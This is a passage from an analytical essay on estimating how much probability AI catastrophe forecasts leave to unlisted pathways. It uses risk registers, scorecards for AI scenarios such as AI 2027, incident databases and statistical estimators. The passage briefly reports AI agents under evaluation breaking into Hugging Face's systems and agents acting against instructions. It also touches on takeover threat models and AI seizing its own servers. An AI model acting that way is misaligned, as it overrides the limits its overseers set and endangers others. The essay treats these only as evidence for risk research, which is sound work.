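The inquiry found that a coronavirus outbreak at pandemic scale was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, a related disease, and called the omission of that scenario "a fundamental error". It rejected some witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. As in the engineering cases, people knew about the danger but had left it off a particular list.

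Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had the same gap because their governments copied the UK's method or relied on its assessment. The only edition of Scotland's assessment, published in 2018, mostly replaced the UK's population figures with Scottish ones. Counting these as four independent lists would exaggerate the evidence. AI forecasters also read and borrow from each other's lists, so if five lists omit a pathway, four of them may have copied the omission from the first.

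### Who had thought of a coronavirus

Other officials in the British government had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, in which travellers brought MERS into England. Eight months later the government held a much larger exercise, Cygnus, about an influenza pandemic. In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States ran Event 201, in which a new coronavirus spread from pigs to humans and killed 65 million people in eighteen months. The center later explained that the exercise was not a prediction.

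An exercise covers one scenario, so it would be unfair to judge it as a list of possible outcomes. Officials who practise for influenza aren't denying that other diseases exist. But Exercise Alice and Event 201 both simulated coronavirus outbreaks, so the idea was available to anyone compiling a risk register.

The US National Intelligence Council had also included a pandemic in *Global Trends*, the long-range report it has published every few years since 1997. The 2008 edition described a pandemic caused by a new respiratory disease and named the SARS coronavirus as one candidate. The 2012 edition listed a severe pandemic in a table of possible "black swans". One of the imagined futures in the 2017 edition included a pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduced travel and slowed trade. The council gave these futures no percentages, but Covid-19 counts as listed under the test above.

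A coronavirus pandemic was therefore missing from the British government's list but present on the American one. British assessors could have moved it out of their residual by spending an afternoon comparing the two lists. An AI forecaster can likewise compare her list of pathways with other people's before she sets r.

For the 2012 edition, the council asked academics to review the four earlier editions in the series. The reviewers wanted more attention to crises and sudden breaks, and they thought the word "trends" suggested too much continuity. Their review is more useful than a famous hit or miss because it covers the whole series, but they didn't count the events that each edition had left out.

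### What risk registers leave out by design

Scenario exercises leave out many outcomes deliberately. The British assessors included a scenario only if it met a minimum likelihood, and they grouped related risks around a single worst case.

Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, surveyed nine national risk registers and the disaster plans of all 50 US states and 13 Canadian provinces and territories. They found that many of the methods can't properly account for rare events. Some planners leave such events out. Others use categories that are too coarse, or rank a small, frequent loss as equal to a huge, rare one. For example, the lowest category in a 1995 American standard covered every event with a chance below 1% a year, so it grouped a flood expected once in 150 years with one expected once in 100,000.

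They conclude that many emergency agencies systematically underestimate risk. They looked at a whole population of lists, so their result doesn't depend on which failures became famous. But they graded the methods and didn't check which disasters later struck, so their result shows the direction of the error but not its size.

A register that lists each risk separately can also omit the harm caused by the response. British assessments of pandemic risk did not cover lockdowns. In April 2022 a government board called this a significant gap, because lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. The inquiry uses the term "domino effect" for cases where one emergency sets off another in this way.

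The AI forecaster's list has the same gap. Suppose a widely used AI model causes a serious accident, and governments respond by switching off every copy at once. If hospitals, power grids and food distributors had come to depend on that model, the shutdown might kill far more people than the accident did. None of her five rows covers this. She could add a sixth row, or leave this outcome in the residual and state that it is included there.

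### The scenario planners' reply

Scenario planners can object that this test doesn't fit their work, since they never claimed that their lists were complete and many of them don't want probabilities attached. The British assessors asked readers to treat each worst case as "a scenario, not a prediction". Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The aim was to use good risk assessment to decide which capabilities the country needed, and then adapt them quickly to events.

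The oil company Shell is the most admired example of this approach. In 1972 Pierre Wack and his colleagues presented its managers with several possible futures, including a group in which the oil-producing countries limited their output and the price rose steeply. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies during a war with Israel, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world so that they would recognise such a crisis early and act on it, and he did not regard the scenarios as a successful forecast.

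The oil crisis counts as listed under the test above. But people still talk about the 1972 scenarios because they turned out well, and Shell has written many others since. That one success is weak evidence of how often events fell outside Shell's lists.

The planners' reply is a fair defence of what Shell did. Managers who are learning to think flexibly don't need a complete list, and they might ignore the less likely scenarios if each had a percentage. The UK inquiry also recommends that planners give less weight to likelihood and more to impact. But without probabilities, planners can't add the scenarios up to a total risk, so they can't fill in the forecaster's last row.

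Planning from scenarios also works only if preparing for the listed scenario helps with the unlisted ones. Portable pumps at a nuclear plant do help in this way, but Britain's influenza plans mostly did not. Planners assumed that the disease would spread whatever anybody did, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. Emma Reed, an official whose job covered pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

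Readers also forget the disclaimer. After the swine flu pandemic of 2009, Deirdre Hine reviewed Britain's response and warned that people could mistake a worst case for a prediction. The inquiry agreed with her and recommended several scenarios for each risk, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case. (Hammond's objection was that her office didn't have the staff.)

### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

Some AI scenarios include dates, which makes them easier to check. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story covering 2022 to 2026. He presented it as the most realistic sequence he could write, and did not assign a probability to the story as a whole.

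*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the scenario's statements about 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 were fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong, though its printed totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6. The fully correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another grader might well get different numbers.

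Kokotajlo reviewed the story's predictions in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen AI assistants that browse the web and work for long periods, and American restrictions on chip exports to China, though he put the restrictions two years too late. He had also expected widespread AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps and new factories to end the chip shortage, but neither happened on the scale he described.

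Those misses were predictions that didn't come true, whereas an error in the residual is a development that happened but wasn't in the story. Kokotajlo mentions one such development, which began with people posting chatbots' stranger answers online. Developers then trained new models on those posts, and the new models repeated and strengthened the pattern. He had predicted arguments over whether chatbots have feelings, but not this.

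He also explains why a full story is much less likely to come true than a single claim. If all 35 statements were independent and each had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be 2.5%. The reviewer should therefore judge such a story, like an accident sequence, by the general kind of development it describes.

Writing the story also helped Kokotajlo find questions to ask. He says he thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe themselves only when he reached the point in the story where it mattered. A forecaster could therefore use a scenario to find pathways even if she gives the scenario itself no weight.

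### *AI 2027* and its sequel

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company whose AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "one of many possible futures" and wrote two endings for it. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

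In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with reality. In February 2026 they estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. They found that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. One exception was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the scenario but at most two months among American companies in reality. In the scenario, incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 also stopped happening in everyday use unless users provoked them. Lifland and Kokotajlo count one 2025 incident as a possible counterexample, in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting.

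People with no stake in the result have reached similar conclusions. *AI 2027 Tracker*, by an AI consultant in Hamburg, follows 53 of the predictions, and about a year after publication it rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Most predictions about what AI can do were running late, while several about security were early. For example, an Anthropic model found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year sooner than the comparable system in the story. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the models behind the scenario and expected slower progress, had considered *AI 2027*'s central scenario far-fetched. A year later they thought many of its specific predictions were close to reality.

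The people who wrote *AI 2027* were themselves surprised by how soon AI sped up AI progress. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, they had published forecasts from a mathematical model. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

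The group had described this outcome in detail in 2025 and then heavily discounted it in 2026. A larger residual for unlisted outcomes wouldn't have helped, because the event belonged to the row they had watched most closely. The miss doesn't prove that the model was wrong, since an outcome with a 4% chance happens one time in 25, and METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3. But Lifland and colleagues think it was wrong and have started looking for the fault.

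### Scenario sets that are hard to fail

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop on four scenarios for 2030. The scenarios combined two uncertainties. One was how suddenly AI would advance and whether a single developer would end up in front. The other was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete. About 20 forecasters and specialists gave probabilities for particular developments, and five or six people answered a typical question.

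The scenarios won't be resolved until 2030, but one group of participants also wrote a dated story to illustrate theirs. In it, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, which is close to what happened. Terrorists then use a model of that strength in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to an international pause on the largest training runs. Throughout the story, China is at least five years behind and can't match even GPT-4. In reality, the best Chinese models are roughly three to six months behind, according to a two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the future of AI.

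That error doesn't refute the scenario, because countries could still agree on a pause for other reasons. Two such questions produce four scenarios, and nearly any version of 2030 will fit one of them at least roughly, so a reviewer can seldom say that the outcome was missing. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also arranges its AI scenarios along two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated it is. In its "Plateau" scenario, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026 and American investment stalls. Events have gone differently, but a faster scenario in the set may fit instead. Sets like these help people prepare for different conditions but are very little help in estimating how often something happens that nobody listed.

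### Two surprises of 2026

A better test is to check whether earlier lists included events that later surprised people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Lists from the year before covered this in general terms. In *AI 2027*, the first advanced system is "a good hacker" because of the same training that teaches it to write code. The scenario's supplementary *Security Forecast* has sections on AI's hacking abilities and on the chance that an AI system would succeed if it tried to take control of its own servers. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI would frighten people with hacking before it frightened them with bioterrorism. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey that included questions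 about AI-enabled cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI. It is fair to count the outcome as listed, though a reviewer who required an entry for agents under evaluation attacking another company might call it absent.

The second surprise came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. They are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

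For years the usual worry about encryption was quantum computers, and writers on security often argued that AI, which runs on ordinary machines, couldn't break it. The verdict on this event changes with the date of the list:

- In April 2025, the three subjects of the *Security Forecast* were how well AI companies protect their systems, hacking and cyberwarfare, and AI control of its own servers. None of these is the mathematics of encryption, although a generous reviewer could stretch "hacking" to include it.
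- In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new ones. He made an exception for the case in which AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. That outcome was listed but discounted.
- On 9 September 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) made the danger its main subject, so by then it was listed.

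The December announcement would have been an unlisted event for someone who wrote a list in April 2025 and never updated it, but not for someone who revised the list that autumn. The size of a residual therefore depends on the age of the list, and in a fast-moving field a list can become badly outdated in a year and a half.

Events of this general kind had happened before any of these lists were written. According to the AI Frontiers version of the September article, a method called SIKE, supposedly safe from quantum computers, had passed early rounds of US government testing. In 2022 researchers broke it with an hour's computing on a standard PC. The 2026 case was new in that AI found the weakness.

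Neither surprise was a catastrophe, so neither tests a forecast of human extinction or of the death of a tenth of humanity. If attackers someday used a flaw in encryption to shut down power and food supplies across several continents, that would fall in the forecaster's fourth row. The December announcement is therefore a reason to reconsider the 0.5% she gave that row, and a weaker reason to change r.

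### What the counts allow

Seven of the comparisons above are clear enough to grade. The table leaves out single rehearsals such as Event 201, scenarios that are still unresolved, and scorecards that start from the predictions.

| Exercise | Probabilities given? | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, 1972 | No | Oil crisis of 1973 | Listed |
| UK risk assessment, 2019 | Yes | Covid-19 | Absent at that size |
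| *Global Trends*, 2017 | No | Covid-19 | Listed |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Only for the timing | AI speeds up AI research | Listed |
| Kokotajlo's version of the model, August 2026 | Yes | AI speeds up AI research | Listed but discounted |
| *AI 2027* and its *Security Forecast*, 2025 | For some questions | Break-in by AI agents | Listed |
| *Security Forecast*, 2025 | For some questions | Weaknesses in cryptography | Absent |

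Two of the seven events (29%) were absent from the scenario exercises. That figure is probably too low, because three of the rows are in the table only because somebody had listed the outcome. Shell's scenarios are famous for their success, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues were looking for faster AI research because they had predicted it. Without those three rows, two of the remaining four events (50%) were absent.

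The verdicts on those four can also depend on how strictly a reviewer matches events to scenarios. A generous reviewer would count Covid-19 under "pandemic" and the cryptography under "hacking" and find nothing absent, while a strict one would add the break-in to the absent events.

| Cases and reading | Absent | Residual share | Residual probability, with 6% listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cases, generous | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
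| All seven, as graded | 2 of 7 | 29% | 2.4% |
| Four cases, as graded | 2 of 4 | 50% | 6% |
| Four cases, strict | 3 of 4 | 75% | 18% |

Even these four aren't independent, since Covid-19 and the work of one small group of AI forecasters each appear twice. Changing one verdict would move the share by 25 percentage points.

The strict reading is too strict for the AI forecaster because her rows are broad. Her share is therefore somewhere between zero and about a half. The two rough figures from engineering, 14% and 40%, are both in that range, so the scenario record gives her no reason to abandon either.

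## Estimating the residual from counts and from time without an event

AI has not yet killed a tenth of humanity by any route, listed or unlisted, but it has contributed to thousands of smaller incidents, and people have been listing its dangers for years. Statisticians can use these records to estimate what the lists are missing without having to imagine the unlisted pathways. Each method rests on an assumption that may not hold for AI, and the estimates differ much more than the methods' simple formulas suggest.

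### Ten quiet years

Kaplan and Garrick estimate how often a turbine will fail at one power plant by using Bayes' theorem to combine general engineering knowledge with the records of that plant and similar plants. They apply the same method to their "other" category, for which the record at every plant is zero events, and call this record "a perfectly good piece of evidence like any other".

Suppose a forecaster considers four possible rates for unlisted AI catastrophes and starts by giving each a probability of 25%. If the true rate is a constant λ per year, the chance of T years without an event is e^(−λT). For each rate, she multiplies the starting probability by that chance, then scales the four results so that they add up to 100%.

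| Possible rate | Starting probability | Chance of ten quiet years | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 25% | 37% | 11% |
| Once in 100 years | 25% | 90% | 28% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 25% | 99% | 30% |
| Once in 10,000 years | 25% | 99.9% | 31% |

Averaged over the four rates, the probability of an unlisted catastrophe between 2027 and 2040 falls from 22% to 13%, and two-thirds of that 13% comes from the top row. Her choice of candidate rates affects the result far more than the evidence does. If she had left out the top row as far-fetched, the ten quiet years would have lowered her estimate only from 4.9% to 4.6%.

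As Kaplan and Garrick explain, a scenario that had already occurred would be on the list, so the "other" category shows zero events however often surprises come. If an analyst is surprised by one new kind of accident every year and adds each to her list afterwards, her "other" category will still show zero events after ten years, although the rate of surprises was one a year. She should instead count the events that were unlisted when they happened. The error makes no difference for AI catastrophes, because none has happened by any route, but it would invalidate the same calculation for smaller AI incidents.

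Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a quicker version of the same calculation. After s events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the eleventh is 1/12, or about 8%. The rule assumes that every year has the same chance of a catastrophe and that, before any evidence, every value of that chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. These assumptions imply a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the first year.

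Over the fourteen years to the end of 2040, the rule gives 56%. It would give the same figure for each of the forecaster's five listed pathways, since none of them has happened either. But six rows can't each have a 56% chance of being the first catastrophe, because those chances would add up to more than 100%. The rule is reasonable for someone who knows only the count, but the forecaster knows more than that.

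A forecaster can avoid choosing starting probabilities by finding the rate at which ten years without an unlisted catastrophe would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−10λ) equal to 5% gives λ = 0.30 per year, the 95% upper bound. By this test, the record counts only against rates above about one catastrophe every three years. At a rate just under the bound, an unlisted catastrophe by 2040 would be about 98% likely.

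She would need about 2,100 years without an event to bring the bound down to a 2% chance by 2040. Reactor engineers can reach such totals by adding up the operating years of many reactors, but there is only one world in which to observe a catastrophe on this scale.

### When the danger is growing

All of this assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe for AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. People would report the death of a tenth of humanity, but the rate of such events could still change with the amount of AI use and how often it causes harm.

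Suppose the danger has been doubling every two years, as AI systems become more capable and people give them more to do. The past ten years then carried as much danger as 2.8 years at today's rate, and the upper bound on today's rate rises from 0.30 to about 1.1 per year. If the doubling continues, the next fourteen years will carry as much danger as 366 years at today's rate. The ten years without an event would then account for less than 1% of the danger over the full 24 years.

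Which years to count is also unclear. Few AI systems of 2016 could have done anything on the forecaster's list. If she starts counting at the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, she has four years without an event, and the bound is 0.75 per year even if she assumes a constant rate.

### Why survivors can't count extinctions

If AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to check the record, so any observer will find no extinction in it, whether the rate was high or low. Given that an observer exists, the chance of ten years without an event would become 100% in every row of the table above, and the revised probabilities would equal the starting ones.

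Some people reject this reasoning, arguing that a high rate would have made their own survival less likely, so being alive is evidence for a low one. The dispute matters less to this forecaster than to someone forecasting extinction, because an event that kills a tenth of humanity can leave survivors to record it. Years without a catastrophe therefore give her some evidence, though weak, about catastrophes near her threshold.

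Survivors can also record smaller incidents, but how much we can learn from them depends on how a catastrophe would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a highly capable system suddenly takes control or kills everyone, from an "accumulative" one. In the latter, lesser harms such as misinformation and security failures weaken institutions until a shock causes a collapse.

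If catastrophe comes by accumulation, today's incidents may be its early stages, and a new kind of incident is direct evidence about unlisted pathways. Incidents such as voice-cloning scams, however numerous, provide almost no evidence about a sudden takeover. The most useful proxies are probably incidents that share a feature with the catastrophe, such as agents acting against instructions or one flaw appearing in many copies of a system. July's break-in at Hugging Face is therefore better evidence about the forecaster's top row than any number of fake celebrity endorsements.

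### Kinds of incident seen only once

Another method estimates the residual from events that have occurred. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared in a sample. Geneticists now use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

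To estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, the Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 200 incidents include 14 kinds that appear only once, the estimate is 14/200, or 7%.

To see why this works, pick one of the 200 incidents at random, hide it, and ask whether its kind appears among the other 199. It is missing from them only if its kind occurred once, which is true of 14 incidents in 200. So someone who had seen the other 199 would have met a new kind 7% of the time, and one extra incident hardly changes the odds. In symbols, if pⱼ is the probability of kind j and n is the number of incidents:

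expected missing mass = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

expected value of the estimate = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹

Corresponding terms in the two sums differ by one factor of (1 − pⱼ), which is almost 1 for a rare kind of incident. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point for 200 incidents.

Random error is a bigger problem. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n for n incidents. With 200 incidents, that means a typical error of up to 5.5 percentage points, which is large compared with an estimate of 7%.

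Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example with an even smaller sample. A language model is asked 15 times to name an oil producer that is a close ally of the United States. Its answers fall into six groups, three of which appear only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. The true value in the example is 21%. If four groups had appeared only once, the estimate would have been 27%. Vipulanandan and colleagues correct for this sensitivity by moving the estimate towards 50%, which they treat as the least committed value. A forecaster should be wary of that correction, because 50% is also the result of splitting probability equally between "listed" and "unlisted", a split that distorts people's judgement.

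The 7% is a residual share, so with 6% on the listed pathways, the residual probability is about 0.5%. This estimate covers all the unseen kinds together, as a residual should. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) addresses the separate problem of finding a probability for any single unseen kind.

### Trying it on AI incident databases

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li et al., 2025) collects 499 public incidents and sorts them by 14 "failure modes". The most common, malicious use, appeared 198 times, and the rarest, failure of commonsense reasoning, appeared twice. No failure mode appeared exactly once, so Good–Turing gives a suspiciously reassuring estimate of zero for the missing mass.

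That zero comes largely from the way people make categories. Li and colleagues added failure modes to fit themes they found in the incidents, and broad categories can include unusual incidents. When they sorted incidents by type of output, they merged an initially separate category for computer code into text because it contained only three incidents. Such merging removes the rare categories that the estimate depends on.

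The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, shows how much the estimate can change. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. One theme, with 18 incidents, covers robots, vehicles and other systems in the physical world. The first 16 are nine robotaxi incidents, two in which delivery robots hit bus shelters, and one each involving a surgical navigation tool, a humanoid robot, an earthquake alert service, a driver-assistance system and an unmanned naval vessel.

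| What counts as a kind | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole theme | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| The type of system | 7 | 5 | 31% |
| Each event by itself | 16 | 16 | 100% |

As with the accident reviews, the forecaster should use categories as broad as her own rows, which here means roughly the type of system. But 16 incidents are far too few to give a reliable figure.

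She would also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats as unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the nine robotaxi incidents were a single recurring failure, there would be eight incidents and six kinds seen once, and the middle estimate would rise from 31% to 75%. The choice can change the count by much more than this. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries in the same database and used software to estimate that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

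The method also assumes that incidents are independent draws from a source that stays the same, and incident databases meet neither condition. Atherton noticed fake political videos around an election in Kosovo, searched backwards through local news and added more than a dozen entries. A search like this can turn a kind of incident seen once into one seen many times, which lowers the estimate without any change in the world. The mix of incidents also shifts. The proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies the database's entries.

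The large number of fraud reports also distorts the estimate. Fraud accounts for 329 of the 426 incidents caused by malicious actors in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. If reporters added 200 more scams to the invented sample of 200 incidents, the estimate would fall from 7% to 3.5%. The next report would be less likely to describe a new kind of incident, but new kinds would still appear as often as before, and an unlisted catastrophe would be no less likely.

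Li and colleagues note that their source databases define an incident as a single event, so damage that builds up over years seldom appears in the sample. The outcome in the forecaster's fifth row, in which people gradually hand the economy to AI, might never produce an entry.

An estimate of zero is especially suspect. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about how probability is spread over the kinds, no method can estimate the missing mass with a reliably small error relative to its size. If the true value is 0.1%, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but that error matters greatly in a forecast of rare catastrophes.

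### Counting what falls in an "other" box

Other researchers use a fixed list of categories. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases into 9,001 AI incidents and assigned each to one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository. In the subset of 1,901 incidents that they analysed most closely, 22 of the 24 types occurred. Their procedure could not have found a risk outside the 24, because it assigned every incident to one of them. The two absent types are not a residual, since they are listed risks that did not appear in the sample, whereas a residual covers outcomes missing from the list.

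An incident list with an "other" category is more informative. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools with some independence. It sorts the events by how they began into seven named families, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and an eighth called "other", which holds 113 events, or 23%. If the residual share were 23%, the forecaster's residual probability would be 1.8%.

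This is one of the few direct counts of an "other" category in AI, but the share could be too high or too low. Some events may be in "other" because the reports describe them badly, which would make the share too high. But the researchers defined the families after seeing the incidents, and a list written beforehand would probably have missed more. Most of the events are also vulnerabilities or demonstrations, and only 184 caused real harm.

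Allmendinger and colleagues do have lists written beforehand, because American companies must tell investors about their important risks. The researchers checked whether a company had disclosed the relevant type of AI risk before each of the 1,901 incidents, and in 1,049 cases (55%) it had not. Companies' filings covered 67% of incidents in which systems failed or were attacked, but only 2% of those that damaged public information, democracy or the distribution of power.

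All 24 types were publicly known by the end of the period, so a lack of imagination explains little about those omissions. Companies write for investors, who may not lose money when an election is disrupted. The 55% therefore shows how much a list can miss when its compilers have a narrower purpose than its readers. A borrowed list of AI pathways may have similar gaps if it was compiled for a narrower purpose than the forecaster's.

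### Two teams, two lists

The overlap between independent lists offers a way to count pathways that nobody has named. Suppose one team names 20 pathways, another names 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it found half of everything there is to find, its 15 pathways are half the total, so there are 30 in all:

total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

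Together, the teams named 25 different pathways, which leaves five that neither thought of. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Small changes in the overlap greatly change the estimated number of missing pathways. If the teams have 12 pathways in common, the estimated total is 25, of which they have named 23, so two are missing. If they have eight in common, the estimated total is between 37 and 38, of which they have named 27, so about ten are missing. Decisions such as whether "AI-assisted coup" and "AI seizes control" are the same pathway could easily change the overlap by four.

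The calculation also assumes that every pathway is equally easy to find and that the teams don't influence each other. If some pathways are obvious and others obscure, both teams will find the obvious ones, and the large overlap will make their lists look nearly complete. Suppose there are 60 pathways, 20 obvious and 40 obscure, and each team has a 70% chance of finding each obvious one and a 5% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team names 16, with about 10 in common, so the estimated total is about 26. Together the teams have named about 22, so they would conclude that they had missed about four pathways when they had missed about 38.

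The MIT AI Risk Repository now lists 24 types of AI risk, one more than when MIT CSAIL announced it. Peter Slattery, who leads the project, worried at the time about "collective blind spots". His team had found 43 published classifications of AI risk. According to *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024), the average classification covered 34% of the team's 23 risk types, and the fullest covered 70%. If the 43 were independent and equally likely to include any type, the chance that all of them would miss a given type would be 0.66⁴³, or about 1 in 57 million, which would have implied that the list of 23 was complete.

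Kumar and colleagues decline to draw this kind of conclusion from their own data. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidate incidents and removed 115 duplicates. They say the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events were never disclosed, because the sources overlap and aren't random samples. Incidents that companies keep secret don't appear in any of the 17 kinds of source.

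Even a perfect count of the missing pathways would not show how probable they are. Five missing out of 30 is 17%, which gives a residual probability of 1.2% if the missing pathways are as likely, on average, as the named ones. They may be less likely, since people tend to think of the most likely dangers first. But a single missing pathway could be more dangerous than the other 29 together.

### How fast new pathways turn up

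If people keep searching and find less and less, there may be little left to find. Suppose researchers find eight, four and two new pathways in three successive four-year periods. If the number keeps halving, they will find 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two more in total, so the 14 already found would be seven-eighths of all the pathways. This calculation is valid only if search effort is steady, the categories keep the same width and no new pathways arise in the meantime.

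The MIT AI Risk Repository is the obvious place to look for such a decline. Its *Repository Update* (2025) gives rounded figures for each version.

| Version | Classifications added | Risk categories added | Categories per classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

There is no sign of a decline, but these figures are weak evidence about new dangers. The repository extracts entries from each document separately, so one risk can appear many times in different words, and a long document adds more entries than a short one. At a broader level, the number of risk types rose by only one as 31 documents were added after August 2024. Li and colleagues similarly found that only one of 41 harms was missing from the literature they had reviewed: the flooding of places such as magazines'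 submission pages with AI-generated material. The same literature can therefore look far from complete or almost complete, depending on how broad the categories are.

The forecaster's rows are broad pathways to catastrophe. Nobody seems to have counted new ones systematically, but a rough history is possible. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book made takeover by a single AI system prominent, although Kasirzadeh traces the fear of machines dominating humanity back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. The researchers' 2020 survey cited a 2016 text for deliberate misuse and a 2018 text for war. Its two scenarios about many AI systems with the wrong goals come from a 2019 essay. Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway followed in 2024, and she notes that other scholars had already begun to move beyond sudden takeover.

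That makes five additions in the twelve years since 2014, four of them by 2019. At the average pace since 2014, people would add about six more by the end of 2040. At the pace since 2020, they would add two. If each were as likely as the average row in the invented forecast (1.2%), the residual would be 7% at the first pace and 2.4% at the second.

The slowdown may not be real. The 2020 survey gathered the earlier pathways into one list, while the later count comes from a single paper and leaves out the unpublished scenarios that the survey's respondents described. Popular pathways also tend to look older and more distinct in hindsight. On the other hand, if people think of the most likely pathways first, 1.2% is too high for a pathway added late. New abilities can also make new pathways possible, so even a thorough search in 2020 could not have found everything that matters in 2026.

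### Counts beside judgements

The next table compares the estimates from real AI records with the judged share from the 2020 survey. Each residual probability is based on an assumed listed total of 6%.

| Basis | Residual share | Residual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing, 499 incidents in 14 failure modes | 0% | 0% |
| Agent incidents in the "other" family | 23% | 1.8% |
| Pathways added since 2020, continued to 2040 | 29% | 2.4% |
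| Good–Turing, 16 incidents by type of system | 31% | 2.7% |
| Pathways added since 2014, continued to 2040 | 54% | 7% |
| Incidents of a type the company had not disclosed | 55% | 7.4% |
| Judged share in the 2020 survey | 20% to 25% | 1.5% to 2% |

The table omits the years without an event because they don't give a share. They are consistent with almost any residual, and the 4.6% and 13% calculated from them mostly reflect the rates the forecaster chose to consider.

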